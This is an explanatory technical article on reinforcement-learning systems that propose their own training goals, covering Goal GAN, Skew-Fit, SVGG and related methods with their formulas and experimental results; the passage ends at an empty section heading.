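# Goal-proposing teachers and asymmetric self-play in reinforcement learning

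## Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning and the parts of a goal-proposing system

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Usually an engineer picks the task and the program practises it. Some systems instead have one component that proposes goals, the *proposer*, and another that learns to reach them, the *solver*. Researchers build these systems because a learner gains little from tasks it always fails or always completes, and because they don't want to write a graded series of tasks (a *curriculum*) by hand for every new robot or game. The main designs are Goal GAN, Skew-Fit, AMIGo, asymmetric self-play and the setter-solver method. Language models have since taken on both roles, writing problems and then solving them. Depending on the paper, the proposer may be called a generator, a teacher, Alice, a setter or a conjecturer, and the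 solver a student or Bob.

### Policies that take a goal as input

At each moment the learner and its surroundings are in some *state*. For a walking robot, the state covers the position of the body and the angles and speeds of the joints. The learner takes an *action*, the state changes, and a reward function returns a number, the *reward*. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an attempt, or episode. Training with one reward function produces a policy for one task.

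A *goal-conditioned policy* takes two inputs, the current situation and a goal, so the same policy can guide an agent to the door or to the window depending on the goal. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of one learner with many goals to Leslie Kaelbling's 1993 work. Early versions kept a separate estimate of future reward for every goal. In 2015 Tom Schaul and colleagues replaced these separate estimates with a single neural network that takes the goal as an input, so what it learned about one goal carried over to others.

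Each goal needs its own reward, and the usual choice is very plain. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the paper that introduced Goal GAN, define it this way for a goal *g* and a state *s*:

reward = 1 if d(f(s), g) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise.

Here f keeps only the part of the state that the goal is about (for a robot in a maze, its position on the floor and not its joint angles), d measures distance, and ε is the tolerance. The episode ends on success, so its total reward is either 1 or 0, and the average over many attempts is the probability of reaching *g* in the time allowed. Florensa and colleagues call the average of that probability over all the goals of interest *coverage*. A reward given only for success, and not for getting closer, is a *sparse reward*. It suits problems where it is easier to recognise arrival than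 to measure progress. In a maze, for example, the point nearest the target in a straight line may be on the wrong side of a wall.

Sparse rewards make it hard to choose practice goals. In one experiment by Florensa and colleagues, a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze has 500 time steps to get within half a metre of a goal. The maze measures 6 metres by 6 and sits in the middle of a 10-metre square. If goals are drawn at random from the whole square, at least 64 in every 100 land outside the maze, and nearly all of those are beyond the reach of any policy. Most goals inside the maze are also out of reach at first, because an untrained robot that twitches on the spot succeeds only at points within half a metre of its body. That disc covers about 0.8 square metres, so fewer than one goal in a hundred lands in it. All other attempts earn exactly zero. The learning algorithm works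 by comparing attempts that earned more with attempts that earned less, so it can't learn from a batch of zeros.

Randomly drawn goals worked very poorly in the maze. Adding a penalty for distance did not fix this, because the robot learned to stand still to avoid further penalties. Random drawing also wastes a larger share of goals as the goal space gains dimensions. In another test, the feasible region filled 20% of a two-dimensional goal space and a rapidly shrinking share as dimensions were added, and random drawing performed worse as that share fell.

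### Hindsight experience replay

An agent can learn from failed attempts. A hockey player who misses the net to the right has still learned how to hit a puck to that spot. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) turned this observation into an algorithm. Suppose the maze robot sets out for a far corner and ends up a metre from where it began. The algorithm stores every step of the attempt with the original goal, for which the reward is zero throughout. It then stores the same steps again with the place the robot reached as the goal and recomputes the reward, so the second copy records a success.

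The swap is valid because the goal affects which actions the robot chooses but not the physics, so the same actions would have had the same consequences under any other goal. The method needs an *off-policy* learning algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose. It also needs a way to compute, for any state, a goal that the state satisfies. When goals are positions in a maze, the robot's coordinates in that state can serve as the goal.

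Relabelling produced large gains. In a toy problem, the learner must turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time, and it gets a signal only when it reaches the target. A standard algorithm succeeded with strings of up to 13 bits, and the same algorithm with relabelling succeeded with 50. On three simulated robot-arm tasks (pushing a box, sliding a puck, and picking up a box and placing it), the baseline solved none, while the version with relabelling solved all three almost perfectly. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) describes hindsight replay as the ubiquitous relabelling method for binary rewards.

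Relabelling does not make a proposer unnecessary, because it changes what the solver learns from an attempt but does not determine where the next attempt should go. Andrychowicz and colleagues call their method an implicit curriculum, since the places the robot reaches, and hence the relabelled goals, get harder as the policy improves. But if the robot keeps receiving the far corner as its goal, it gets better at reaching points near the start, and whether it ever moves further out depends on random noise in its actions and on how well the network generalises from goals it has reached to the goal it was asked for. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023) argues that such methods explore mainly through this generalisation, and that it is unreliable across domains.

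A learner with hindsight replay must still come across a goal, or one much like it, before it can learn that goal. There was a hint of this problem in the original experiments, where Andrychowicz and colleagues started half the pick-and-place training episodes with the box already in the gripper because at first they could not train a policy any other way. They later found this unnecessary if some of the goals lay on the table and others in the air. Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem systematically in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*. When they asked such a learner to lift a box higher and higher, it eventually could not solve the task in reasonable time.

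Hindsight replay is often enough by itself, but where it fails it can fail completely. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Per-Context Reverse Curricula for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, compared learners trained with hindsight replay from the ordinary starting position to learners that began some episodes partway through the task. In a medium-sized maze, the partway starts sped up learning but made almost no difference to final success, 62% against 63%. When all the goals for a box were in the air, final success was 0% without the partway starts and 100% with them.

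It is less clear how far this generalises. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) reports directed exploration from a different kind of algorithm, a contrastive learner given one hard goal and no reward. Before its first success, the simulated arm learned to move its hand, then to push a block, then to pick it up. According to the paper, nobody has a clear theoretical explanation for this. In an exploratory comparison by Aphale and Singh, a contrastive learner removed the difficulty in the maze but not in the box-lifting task. A proposer is therefore one of several remedies for a learner that never gets far enough to learn. Andrychowicz and colleagues noted at the time that it also combines easily with relabelling.

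### SAGG-RIAC, a forerunner

Robots were choosing their own practice goals before deep reinforcement learning. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, built a system called SAGG-RIAC that chose goals by learning progress. In their main simulation, an arm with 15 joints had to learn to put its hand at given points on a plane. The system divided the plane into regions and scored each attempt for competence, from 0 for reaching the goal down to −1 for getting no nearer. A region's interest was the size of the change in total score between the older and newer halves of its most recent attempts. Drops counted as well as gains, so that the robot would return to a skill it had lost, for instance after damage to its body. In 70% of cases the next goal came from a region picked in proportion to its interest, in 20%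 from anywhere, and in 10% from close to the worst failure in an interesting region. The system also counted points the hand reached by accident as achieved goals, an idea similar to hindsight replay, which came four years later. When the goal space was about a hundred times larger than the area the arm could reach, SAGG-RIAC was the only method tested that learned efficiently, while random goal choice mostly attempted points the arm could not reach. At four hundred times, random joint movements did better, and Baranes and Oudeyer concluded that a person still had to set rough limits on the space. Florensa and colleagues later found a different weakness in their own adaptation of the method. It kept adding divisions in areas that already had many, which slowed the spread into new areas.

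### Five parts, and who fixes them

SAGG-RIAC already has all the parts needed to describe its successors. The table lists them, with the arm experiment as the example.

| Part | What it is | Who fixes it | In the arm experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal space | The set of goals the proposer can express | Usually people; some systems learn it from data | Hand positions inside a rectangle |
| Success test | The check that decides whether an attempt reached its goal | Usually people; a few systems learn a measure of distance | Distance from hand to goal, with a tolerance |
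| Proposer | The component that supplies the next goal | People choose its form; experience shapes what it supplies | The rule that divides the plane and picks a point |
| Proposer's objective | The reward or loss that determines which goals the proposer learns to supply | People | Recent change in competence |
| Solver | The component that tries to reach the goal | People choose the learning method; practice supplies the skill | Learned models of how the joints move the hand |

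In this scheme, hindsight replay is part of the solver. Pitis and colleagues make the same distinction, treating selecting a goal, rewarding an attempt and relabelling the attempt afterwards as separate steps. A designer can change any of these steps without changing the others.

People design more of a goal-proposing system than the phrase "sets its own goals" suggests. Colas and colleagues use the word *autotelic* for agents that generate their own goals, and they apply it to any system that selects its goals, even if engineers fixed the encoding of goals, the range of valid ones and the test for success. Most of the systems in their survey are of this kind. The choice of goal space matters because a proposer limited to positions on the floor can never propose that a robot stand on its hind legs. A good goal space is also hard to design. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning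 for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists defining the goal space and the reward for reaching a goal among the field's main challenges, and notes that both often require task-specific knowledge.

Defining the success test also involves choices. In a maze, each state corresponds to one position and so to one goal. Matthews and colleagues use Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world every episode, and wrote 512 goals for it, from standing next to a tree to standing next to the final boss. Many states can satisfy the same Craftax goal, and one state can satisfy several goals, so the simple mapping from state to goal that hindsight replay relies on no longer holds. Their system has no real proposer, since it draws goals uniformly from the list, yet it learns many of the hard ones by using every step of experience to update its estimates for all 512. The list probably helps,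 because it includes many easy goals that lie on the way to hard ones, which a proposer would otherwise have to find.

The designs differ most in the proposer's objective. Colas and colleagues group these objectives by whether they favour goals of intermediate difficulty, goals in rarely visited areas, or goals on which the solver is making progress. The *designers' purpose* is what the people who built the system want the trained solver to be able to do. All of these objectives are stand-ins for that purpose, and none is defined in terms of it.

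In the arm experiment, a proposed goal is a point on the plane, the proposer's objective is change in competence, and the designers' purpose is an arm that can put its hand anywhere within reach. The proposer followed its objective throughout training, but early on the objective diverged from the designers' purpose. Baranes and Oudeyer report that the system at first chose goals almost entirely in places the arm could not reach. Each of the large unreachable regions included a small reachable area at its edge, which the arm had already mastered, so the region's average competence started high. The average fell as failures accumulated, and the objective rewarded falls in competence as well as gains. This phase ended once the system had divided the plane more finely, and it helped to mark out the limits of the arm's reach.

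Such systems are of interest for AI safety because the goals they pursue may not match their designers' purpose. These goals are *self-generated objectives* in the literal sense, since the system sets them and no person specifies them. People do write the proposer's objective, but that objective may not match their purpose either, and a proposer can score well on it with goals that nobody wanted. Using a language model as the proposer may not close this gap, since language models can select different goals from humans (*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, 2026). The question is what happens to the designers' purpose when a system chooses its own goals under an objective that only approximates that purpose, and how much this depends on the parts that people keep fixed.

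## How Goal GAN proposes goals the learner sometimes reaches

Goal GAN chooses goals by difficulty. Its designers want coverage, a high average chance of success over all the goals of interest, but coverage does not appear in the proposer's objective. The proposer learns instead to supply goals that the current solver reaches some of the time. Florensa and colleagues call these *goals of intermediate difficulty*. For the policy π in a given round of training, they are all the goals *g* with

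R_min ≤ R(g, π) ≤ R_max,

where R(g, π) is the probability that the policy reaches *g* in the time allowed, R_min is 0.1 and R_max is 0.9. The lower limit excludes goals that would return almost nothing but zeros. The upper limit keeps training from settling on a few goals that the solver has already mastered.

This rule helps the solver cover the goal space only under certain assumptions. Practice on some goals has to help with nearby ones, at least enough for the solver to reach them sometimes. These nearby goals then enter the band as mastered goals leave it, and the band moves outward through the goal space. Florensa and colleagues also assume that if the solver can reach a goal at all, some policy reaches it reliably. Otherwise a goal could stay in the band indefinitely.

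### One round of training

The band moves whenever the policy changes, so nobody can list its goals in advance. Goal GAN learns to imitate examples of them with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a pair of neural networks of a kind that can also produce images. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into a goal. The other, the discriminator, scores goals, and the generator learns from the scores. A round goes like this:

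1. The generator produces new goals, and the program mixes in old ones from earlier rounds. In the maze experiments there were 200 new goals and 100 old ones.
2. The solver trains on the mixture with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm and the sparse reward of 1 or 0.
3. The program works out the solver's success rate on each goal and labels the goal 1 if the rate lies in the band and 0 if it does not.
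4. The discriminator and the generator train on the labelled goals.

Goal GAN also trains the learner on old goals because a neural network tends to lose skills it is no longer trained on. The program saves a goal only if it lies further than the success tolerance from every goal already saved, so the store can't fill up with near-copies from one corner of the maze.

In the first round, an untrained generator would propose more or less random goals. Nearly all of them would be out of reach, so the generator would have no good examples to imitate. Florensa and colleagues therefore run the untrained policy first, record the states it happens to visit, and train the GAN in the usual way to produce goals that resemble those states. For the four-legged robot (the "ant") in the maze, these goals are points close to where it starts.

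### What four attempts can show

The program labels goals using the attempts that trained the solver, so it needs no extra ones. The labels are slightly out of date because the policy has changed since those attempts, but learning was only slightly better when Florensa and colleagues ran three fresh attempts per goal instead.

The labels are also noisy, because most goals get no more than four attempts. After four attempts, the measured success rate can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The program keeps goals with one, two or three successes and rejects those with none or four. The exact thresholds hardly matter, because any lower limit between 0 and 0.25 and any upper limit between 0.75 and 1 would produce the same labels.

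In effect, a goal passes if the solver has both succeeded and failed at it. If the true chance of success is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing after four attempts is

1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴.

A goal that the solver reaches half the time passes 88% of the time. A goal with a true success rate of 20%, well inside the band, is wrongly rejected 41% of the time, and one with a rate of 5%, which should fail, passes 19% of the time. So although the band is defined with sharp cutoffs, the chance of passing varies smoothly with the true success rate and peaks at one half.

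With a single attempt, no goal can pass. With two, the formula reduces to 2p(1 − p). *No Regrets* (2024), a later study of how to select training levels, deliberately uses half this quantity, p(1 − p), and calls it the *learnability* of a level. Here *p* is the chance of a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement.

### The loss and its negative examples

Write D(g) for the discriminator's score of a goal, G(z) for the goal that the generator makes from random numbers *z*, and *y* for the label. The discriminator learns to minimise

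average over attempted goals of [ y (D(g) − 1)² + (1 − y)(D(g) + 1)² ] + average over *z* of (D(G(z)) + 1)²,

and the generator learns to minimise

average over *z* of D(G(z))².

The discriminator's loss has two terms, one lowest when a goal with label 1 scores 1 and the other lowest when a newly generated goal scores −1. Both terms come from an existing design, the least-squares GAN. The generator's loss is lowest when its goals score 0. Where good goals and generated goals are equally common, the discriminator's best score is exactly 0, the average of its two targets, so the generator's loss is at its minimum once its output matches the good goals.

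Florensa and colleagues added the (1 − y) term, which pulls the scores of rejected goals towards −1. A generator that keeps proposing such goals then receives a penalty close to 1 for each. An ordinary GAN would learn only from the good examples and discard the rest, which would be wasteful here because good examples are scarce. However, the label is 0 whether a point is inside a wall, too far away or already mastered by the solver, so it doesn't show why a goal was rejected.

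### Ants, mazes and a point in six dimensions

Florensa and colleagues tested the method on the ant in a 10-by-10-metre open square and in the U-shaped maze, with ten random seeds each. In the open square, the generated goals formed a ring that widened around the starting point. In the maze, they moved along the corridor as the ant improved. Goal GAN learned faster in both environments than uniform sampling, SAGG-RIAC and an adapted form of asymmetric self-play, in which a second policy sets goals by reaching them. The published curves understate Goal GAN's advantage over self-play because they leave out the attempts used to train the second policy, which were as numerous as the solver's.

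Two variants of Goal GAN help explain why it works. One ignored the labels and trained the generator on every goal attempted in the previous round. Its goals still spread outward because the program adds random noise to the generator's output, but the spread was unrelated to what the solver could do, and learning was slower. The other variant drew goals uniformly from the feasible area and kept only those in the band. Checking so many goals took orders of magnitude more work, so this variant served as an estimate of the best possible result, and Goal GAN came close to it.

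That is surprising, because only about 20% of the goals in the maze had the intended difficulty, and the share stayed near that level as the policy improved. The count includes old goals, which make up a third of the mixture, so at most about 30% of the generator's own goals had the intended difficulty. This is probably due in part to the added noise, which has a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, twice the half-metre tolerance.

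A maze with several branching paths tested whether the generator could follow a band of goals that had split into separate pieces. The solver was a simple moving point. Coverage was 0.014 after the first round, 0.53 after ten, 0.78 after thirty and 0.98 after a hundred. The generator placed goals on several fronts at once, without anyone specifying how many there were.

The last experiment increased the number of dimensions. The point could move freely along a strip, but in each added dimension it could move only 0.3 units either way, while the space extended 5 units either way. Florensa and colleagues put the feasible share of the space at 0.00023 in six dimensions. After 200 rounds, averaged over five seeds, adding dimensions had reduced Goal GAN's coverage much less than that of uniform sampling. The variant that ignored labels also lost coverage, because nothing kept its goals inside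 the narrow feasible region. The distance penalty had taught the ant to stand still, but it produced a perfect score here because the best policy is to move in a straight line. Goal GAN is therefore most useful where nobody can specify a good measure of progress.

### Later tests by other groups

Goal GAN has done less well when tested by other researchers. *Automated Curricula Through Setter-Solver Interactions* (Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) reimplemented it for comparison with a new method, which trains its proposer to set goals that are valid, varied and of a range of difficulties. In a simulated 3D room, the two methods performed about equally when the goal was a location. When the goal was to bring a given colour into the centre of view, Goal GAN did worse and tended to propose goals that were too easy. Most colours were impossible to find in the room, and Racanière and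 colleagues suspect that the discriminator used most of its capacity separating possible colours from impossible ones.

*TeachMyAgent* (Romac, Portelas and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger comparison, with 32 seeds per condition. The task was to cross a track with obstacles, and the proposer chose their height and spacing. Unlike an ant reaching new positions on a floor, a walker can't reach new tracks by moving, so the generator had no visited states to start from. Without a set of easy tasks supplied by a person, Goal GAN beat random choice only where most of the tasks were trivial. With such a set, it was among the top three methods in three of the five tests. When Romac and colleagues reset the solver's network twice during training, Goal GAN ended below random choice, though the difference was not statistically significant. The generator and its store of old goals adapted too slowly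 after the solver suddenly became worse.

The researchers who made these comparisons had methods of their own, and the team behind *TeachMyAgent* included designers of learning-progress methods that did well in it. But the comparisons agree on Goal GAN's weaknesses. *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also lists unstable GAN training and the need for careful initialisation as Goal GAN's main drawbacks.

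### Valid goals and new walls

Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2023), in *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, kept the idea of intermediate difficulty and replaced the GAN. Their method, SVGG, separates two matters that Goal GAN's single label runs together, whether a goal is possible and how hard it is:

p_goals(g) ∝ p_skills(g) × p_valid(g).

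For p_skills, a neural network learns from recent attempts to predict the chance of success at any goal. The weight is greatest for goals whose predicted chance is near one half, and it falls off smoothly on both sides. For p_valid, a standard outlier detector draws a boundary around the states the solver has reached so far. The goals are 100 points, called particles. At each update, every particle moves towards higher values of p_goals, and the particles push one another apart.

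The repulsion matters most when the environment changes. Suppose the solver has mastered a maze and someone adds a wall. The success predictor still rates every goal as easy, so difficulty no longer attracts the particles to particular goals, and repulsion spreads them over the whole valid region. Some land behind the new wall. The solver's failures there correct the predictor, and more particles gather in that area. Castanet and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, every large enough reachable area ends up with at least one particle. When they added walls in the middle of training, SVGG recovered its best performance. Goal GAN and the method of Pitis and colleagues, which seeks out rarely reached goals, both levelled off below theirs.

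In fixed environments, SVGG had the best coverage on four small mazes and on two robot-arm tasks with added walls. It did about as well as its competitors in an ant maze and a block-lifting task, where the goal space is smoother. Goal GAN was the weakest of the established methods, and some of its goals lay outside the maze. These results come from only four seeds per environment. In a further experiment, Castanet and colleagues kept SVGG's target distribution but sampled from it with a GAN, and the results were very similar to Goal GAN's. So the GAN seems to have been a bigger problem than aiming for intermediate difficulty.

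The sharp limits also did some harm, as particles that followed a band from 0.3 to 0.7 gave lower coverage than particles that followed the smooth curve. Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025) found the same pattern when they used goals learned from images in *Imagine Beyond!*. A filter with limits of 0.3 and 0.7 made their system worse, while the smooth weighting made it better. They explain that a solver has to try some hard goals to explore. Both tests applied the limits to a network's predictions, which made the cut-off sharp. In the original Goal GAN, noisy labels from four attempts let a fair number of hard goals through, which may have helped.

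### A proposer that looks at the current environment

Goal GAN's generator receives only random numbers as input. It can learn where the walls are in one maze, but if the maze changes every episode, it can't fit its goals to the current one. Racanière and colleagues showed that letting the proposer observe the current environment improves results in this situation. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) uses a more direct method called ULEE.

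ULEE trains on small grid worlds that differ in their rooms, objects and rules for how the objects interact. A separate search policy explores each new world before the solver does, and earns more reward for passing through states that would make hard goals. The candidate goals are states from that search, so every candidate is possible in that world. A network predicts how hard each candidate is for the solver, using information about both the world and the goal, and the program picks at random from those with a difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9. Goal GAN uses the same limits, but ULEE defines difficulty as the solver's failure rate after it has had several episodes to adapt to the world. The solver is not told the goal and has to discover it from the reward, so it is not a goal-conditioned policy.

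In worlds not used in training, the solver reached more than twice as many goals in 20 episodes as either random behaviour or a solver trained with an older method that learns distinguishable skills. Measuring difficulty before adaptation gave worse results, and the gap widened on harder benchmarks. The solver still failed the hardest tasks, earning no reward on 60% of tasks in two of the three benchmarks.

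A person still had to define what counts as a goal, and the choice greatly affected the results. In one version a goal was the number of objects of each kind in the grid, and in the other it was the exact layout of the grid and the agent's position. On a separate door-unlocking task, the solver trained on counts averaged 0.75 and the one trained on layouts averaged 0.02. In large empty rooms the layout version tended to do better, though results varied widely between runs.

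### Success rate as a stand-in

Later methods also train on tasks that the learner sometimes manages, but without using a GAN. *Self-Curriculum Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Shape Control of Deformable Linear Objects* (2026), a robotics method for bending cables and similar objects, draws candidate shapes from past experience and keeps those that a learned simulation predicts the robot would narrowly miss. In language-model training, *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) found that aiming for problems with a success rate of 0.5 worked better than aiming for 0.3 or 0.7, because the other two targets selected more problems that the model always or never solved.

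But a goal can have a middling success rate even when there is nothing to learn. If a door opens at random half the time, a goal behind it would have a success rate of 50% however long the solver practised, and Goal GAN would keep it in most rounds. Florensa and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that reachable goals can be reached reliably. *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (2020), a survey, points out that a proposer rewarded for learning progress, as in SAGG-RIAC, avoids this problem because the solver's success rate on such a goal would not improve. When Florensa and colleagues compared the two criteria on the ant tasks, they found very similar learning, and measuring learning progress took extra attempts. However, those tasks had no goals like the one behind the random door, so the comparison could not test this difference.

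A learnable goal can also be useless. This is rarely a problem when people want the ant to reach every point on the floor, but it is a serious one when the goal space is huge and they care about one distant target. *DISCOVER* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) chooses among goals that the solver has reached before, and scores each one on how reachable it is from the start, how uncertain that estimate is, and how close the goal seems to the target. The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the number of episodes needed depends on the distance to the target and not on the size of the goal space. The method also adjusts the balance between the scoring terms to keep the solver's success rate at a set level, and about 50% worked best. It therefore still uses intermediate difficulty, but a person has to supply the target.

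## How Skew-Fit proposes goals from rarely visited states

Often nobody knows in advance which tasks a robot will have to do. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains the solver to visit as many states as it can, so that a user can later give it any of those states as a goal. The proposer learns to generate goals that resemble the states the solver has already visited, after a correction that makes the rare ones more common. It does not use success rates to choose goals.

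### From visiting many states to setting diverse goals

Pong and colleagues measure the spread of the solver's visits by their *entropy*, which is roughly how unsure an observer would be about where the solver ends up. If it ends in state *s* with probability p(s), the entropy is

H(S) = − Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

measured in bits. A solver that always finishes in the same room has an entropy of 0. One that finishes in each of four rooms equally often has an entropy of 2 bits, since it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out which room it is in. For a fixed set of states, entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely.

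High entropy alone doesn't make a solver useful, because a solver that wanders into a random room also has high entropy but can't be sent to a chosen room. Skew-Fit therefore subtracts H(S|G), the uncertainty about the final state that remains once the goal G is known. Knowing the goal doesn't help predict where the wandering solver ends up, so its score is 2 − 2 = 0. If goals are spread evenly over the four rooms, a solver that always goes to the room it was given scores 2 − 0 = 2.

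This difference is the *mutual information* between goal and final state, and it is symmetrical. The uncertainty about the pair is the same whether one counts the goal first or the state first:

H(G) + H(S|G) = H(S) + H(G|S).

Moving terms across gives

H(S) − H(S|G) = H(G) − H(G|S).

The left side describes the aim of visiting many states in a way that the goal controls. The right side splits this aim into two tasks. The proposer should set diverse goals, which makes H(G) large, and the solver should reach them so reliably that the goal can be inferred from its final state, which makes H(G|S) small. Ordinary goal-conditioned learning already handles the solver's task, since H(G|S) is zero when the solver always reaches its goal. Skew-Fit is a method for making the proposed goals diverse.

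### The skewing step

H(G) is highest when the proposer draws goals uniformly from all valid states. This is easy if the states are positions in an empty room. It is much harder if they are camera images of 48 by 48 pixels, because nearly every possible grid of pixels is meaningless static, and nobody can write down the set of images that the robot's camera could record. The solver can collect valid images by moving around, but most will show the places where it usually goes.

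Skew-Fit corrects for this imbalance in a loop:

1. The proposer supplies goals, the solver attempts them, and the program records the states it visits.
2. A generative model, which can both produce new states and estimate how common a given state is, assigns each recorded state a density q(s).
3. The program gives each recorded state the weight q(s)^α, where α is a negative number, usually between −1 and 0.
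4. It draws a new sample from the recorded states in proportion to these weights.
5. The model trains on the new sample. The next goals come from the model or directly from the sample.

When α is 0, every weight is 1, and the model reproduces the distribution of states the solver already visits. When α is −1, the weight is 1/q(s), which cancels the imbalance exactly if the density estimates are right. Values in between correct the imbalance more slowly but depend less on accurate estimates.

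Suppose the solver visits three states with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model has learned these probabilities exactly. At α = −0.5, multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.84, 0.45 and 0.32. Dividing by their sum, 1.60, gives the new shares. The second round in the table assumes that the solver reaches every goal it gets.

| | First state | Second state | Third state | Entropy |
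|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before skewing | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.16 bits |
| One round at α = −0.5 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 1.47 bits |
| Two rounds at α = −0.5 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 1.55 bits |
| One round at α = −1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.58 bits |

Skew-Fit resamples states according to their weights. It would be simpler to multiply each state's training loss by its weight, but a state with a density near zero gets an enormous weight, so a single odd image can dominate an update. When Pong and colleagues tried this simpler method on pictures of a door, the updates became very erratic at strong settings of α. With resampling, they were about as steady as in ordinary training.

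Skew-Fit can only reweight states that the solver has already visited, because only those are in the sample. The solver reaches new states by accident, when it overshoots a goal or when the model proposes one slightly beyond anything it was trained on. The skewing step then gives these rare states more weight, so the solver practises reaching them regularly.

### What the convergence proof assumes

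Pong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the proposed goals converge to a uniform distribution over the valid states, even though nobody has specified which states are valid. Each round raises the distribution's entropy unless the distribution is already uniform. Entropy has a maximum, so it must converge, and if small changes in the distribution have only small effects, it must converge to that maximum. In the simplest case, where the model's densities match the solver's visits exactly, any α from −1 up to (but not including) 0 works. The proof also allows an unlimited number of samples in each round.

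One condition is *full support*, meaning that the solver has some chance of ending up in every valid state. A little randomness in its actions ensures this if it can reach every state from every other. If the solver cannot reach part of the environment, it collects no samples there, and the goals can spread only over the rest.

The density model can be inexact, as long as its log densities are positively correlated with the true ones over the states the solver visits. Skewing then raises the entropy for negative values of α close enough to zero, though the proof doesn't give the size of this range. If the model ranks the states in reverse order, skewing lowers the entropy. In the example above, a model that believed the probabilities were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 would, at α = −1, shift the shares to 0.86, 0.12 and 0.02.

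The most demanding condition is that the solver reaches states at least as diverse as the goals it receives. If a policy ignores its goal and stays put, the program records the same state every time, however varied the goals are, and the next model learns to propose only that state. An untrained solver behaves much like this, so the proof describes what the proposer does once the solver is competent, while in practice the two have to learn together. The condition may fail even for a good solver in some environments. In *SUN*, a later method for choosing novel goals, Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) trained a learner to explore the positions of a pendulum, and the entropy of its visits fell during training. Reaching the rare positions takes momentum, which the learner can build only by swinging repeatedly through the common ones.

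### Four rooms and an ant in a labyrinth

The first experiment tested the proposer on its own by making the solver nearly perfect. A point in a four-room floor plan, 11 units wide, jumped straight to its goal with a random error of about 0.06 units. That error was too small to carry the point into another room, so it could reach the other rooms only if the proposer set goals progressively further from the start. Without skewing, the goals stayed mostly near the starting position, whereas with α at −1 they soon covered all four rooms almost evenly, averaged over nine random seeds.

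In the second experiment, the solver also had to learn. A simulated four-legged ant practised reaching positions in a labyrinth, and its reward was the negative of its distance from the goal. Pong and colleagues compared Skew-Fit with hindsight replay, Goal GAN and three other methods, using six seeds each, and only Skew-Fit made significant progress. The other goal-choosing methods mostly set goals close to the start. The comparison is a little unfair to Goal GAN, because it tested only Goal GAN's generator, with a different learning algorithm and reward from those it was designed for.

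For the ant, α was −2.5, well outside the range that the simplest proof covers. If the density estimates were exact, that setting would change probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.04, 0.25 and 0.71, with an entropy of 1.03 bits, lower than before skewing. So the ant result, the most impressive in simulation, may come partly from strongly favoring rare states rather than from spreading goals evenly.

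### Goals that collapse, and a real door

Pong and colleagues then applied Skew-Fit to images by building it on RIG (reinforcement learning with imagined goals), an existing method in which a neural network compresses each image to between 4 and 16 numbers and can rebuild an image from them. The same network supplies the density estimates and the reward, which is minus the distance between the compressed current and goal images, so the system learns its own measure of success along with its goals. For the first few thousand steps, the network trains without skewing because its early density estimates are too poor to use.

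The experiments used three simulated robot-arm tasks: opening a door, pushing a puck and picking up an object. Earlier methods usually failed because their proposed goals became too similar. Plain RIG almost always proposed images of a closed door, a puck at its starting point or an object in the same place. This problem reinforces itself, since a model trained mostly on common states proposes them as goals, and the solver's practice then makes them more common. Skew-Fit proposed doors at various angles, pucks in various positions and objects both on the table and in the air. On the pick-up task, most methods lifted the object at a nearly constant rate after the first 100,000 steps, while the rate under Skew-Fit kept rising. After a few chance lifts, the record contained images of a lifted object, and the weighting made them frequent goals.

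Skew-Fit ended closer to the test goals than every other method on all three tasks. The comparison favoured it in two ways. The test goals came from a uniform distribution over valid states, which is what Skew-Fit aims for. Also, RIG as first published began by training on images spread evenly over the possible states, which protected it against collapse. Pong and colleagues left that step out so that both methods started on equal terms. The choice of α mattered less. On each task, an α of −1 gave a better final result than no skewing, though it wasn't always the best value. On the pushing task, skewing halved the final distance from the goal.

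The last test used a real robot arm and a real door, with no reward for opening it and no human-provided goals during training. After every seven and a half minutes of practice, the researchers gave the robot five goal images and judged by eye whether the door ended at the right angle. With Skew-Fit, the robot first opened the door after about three hours and was nearly perfect after five and a half, and the paper reports a final success rate of 95%. With plain RIG, it only began to open the door after five hours. The comparison uses one training run of each method, so luck may explain part of the gap. The researchers had also kept the problem small, with a goal space that confined the hand to a cube 10 centimetres wide and a door that opened to 45 degrees at most, so moving the door was almost the only new thing the robot could do.

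### Aiming for the frontier

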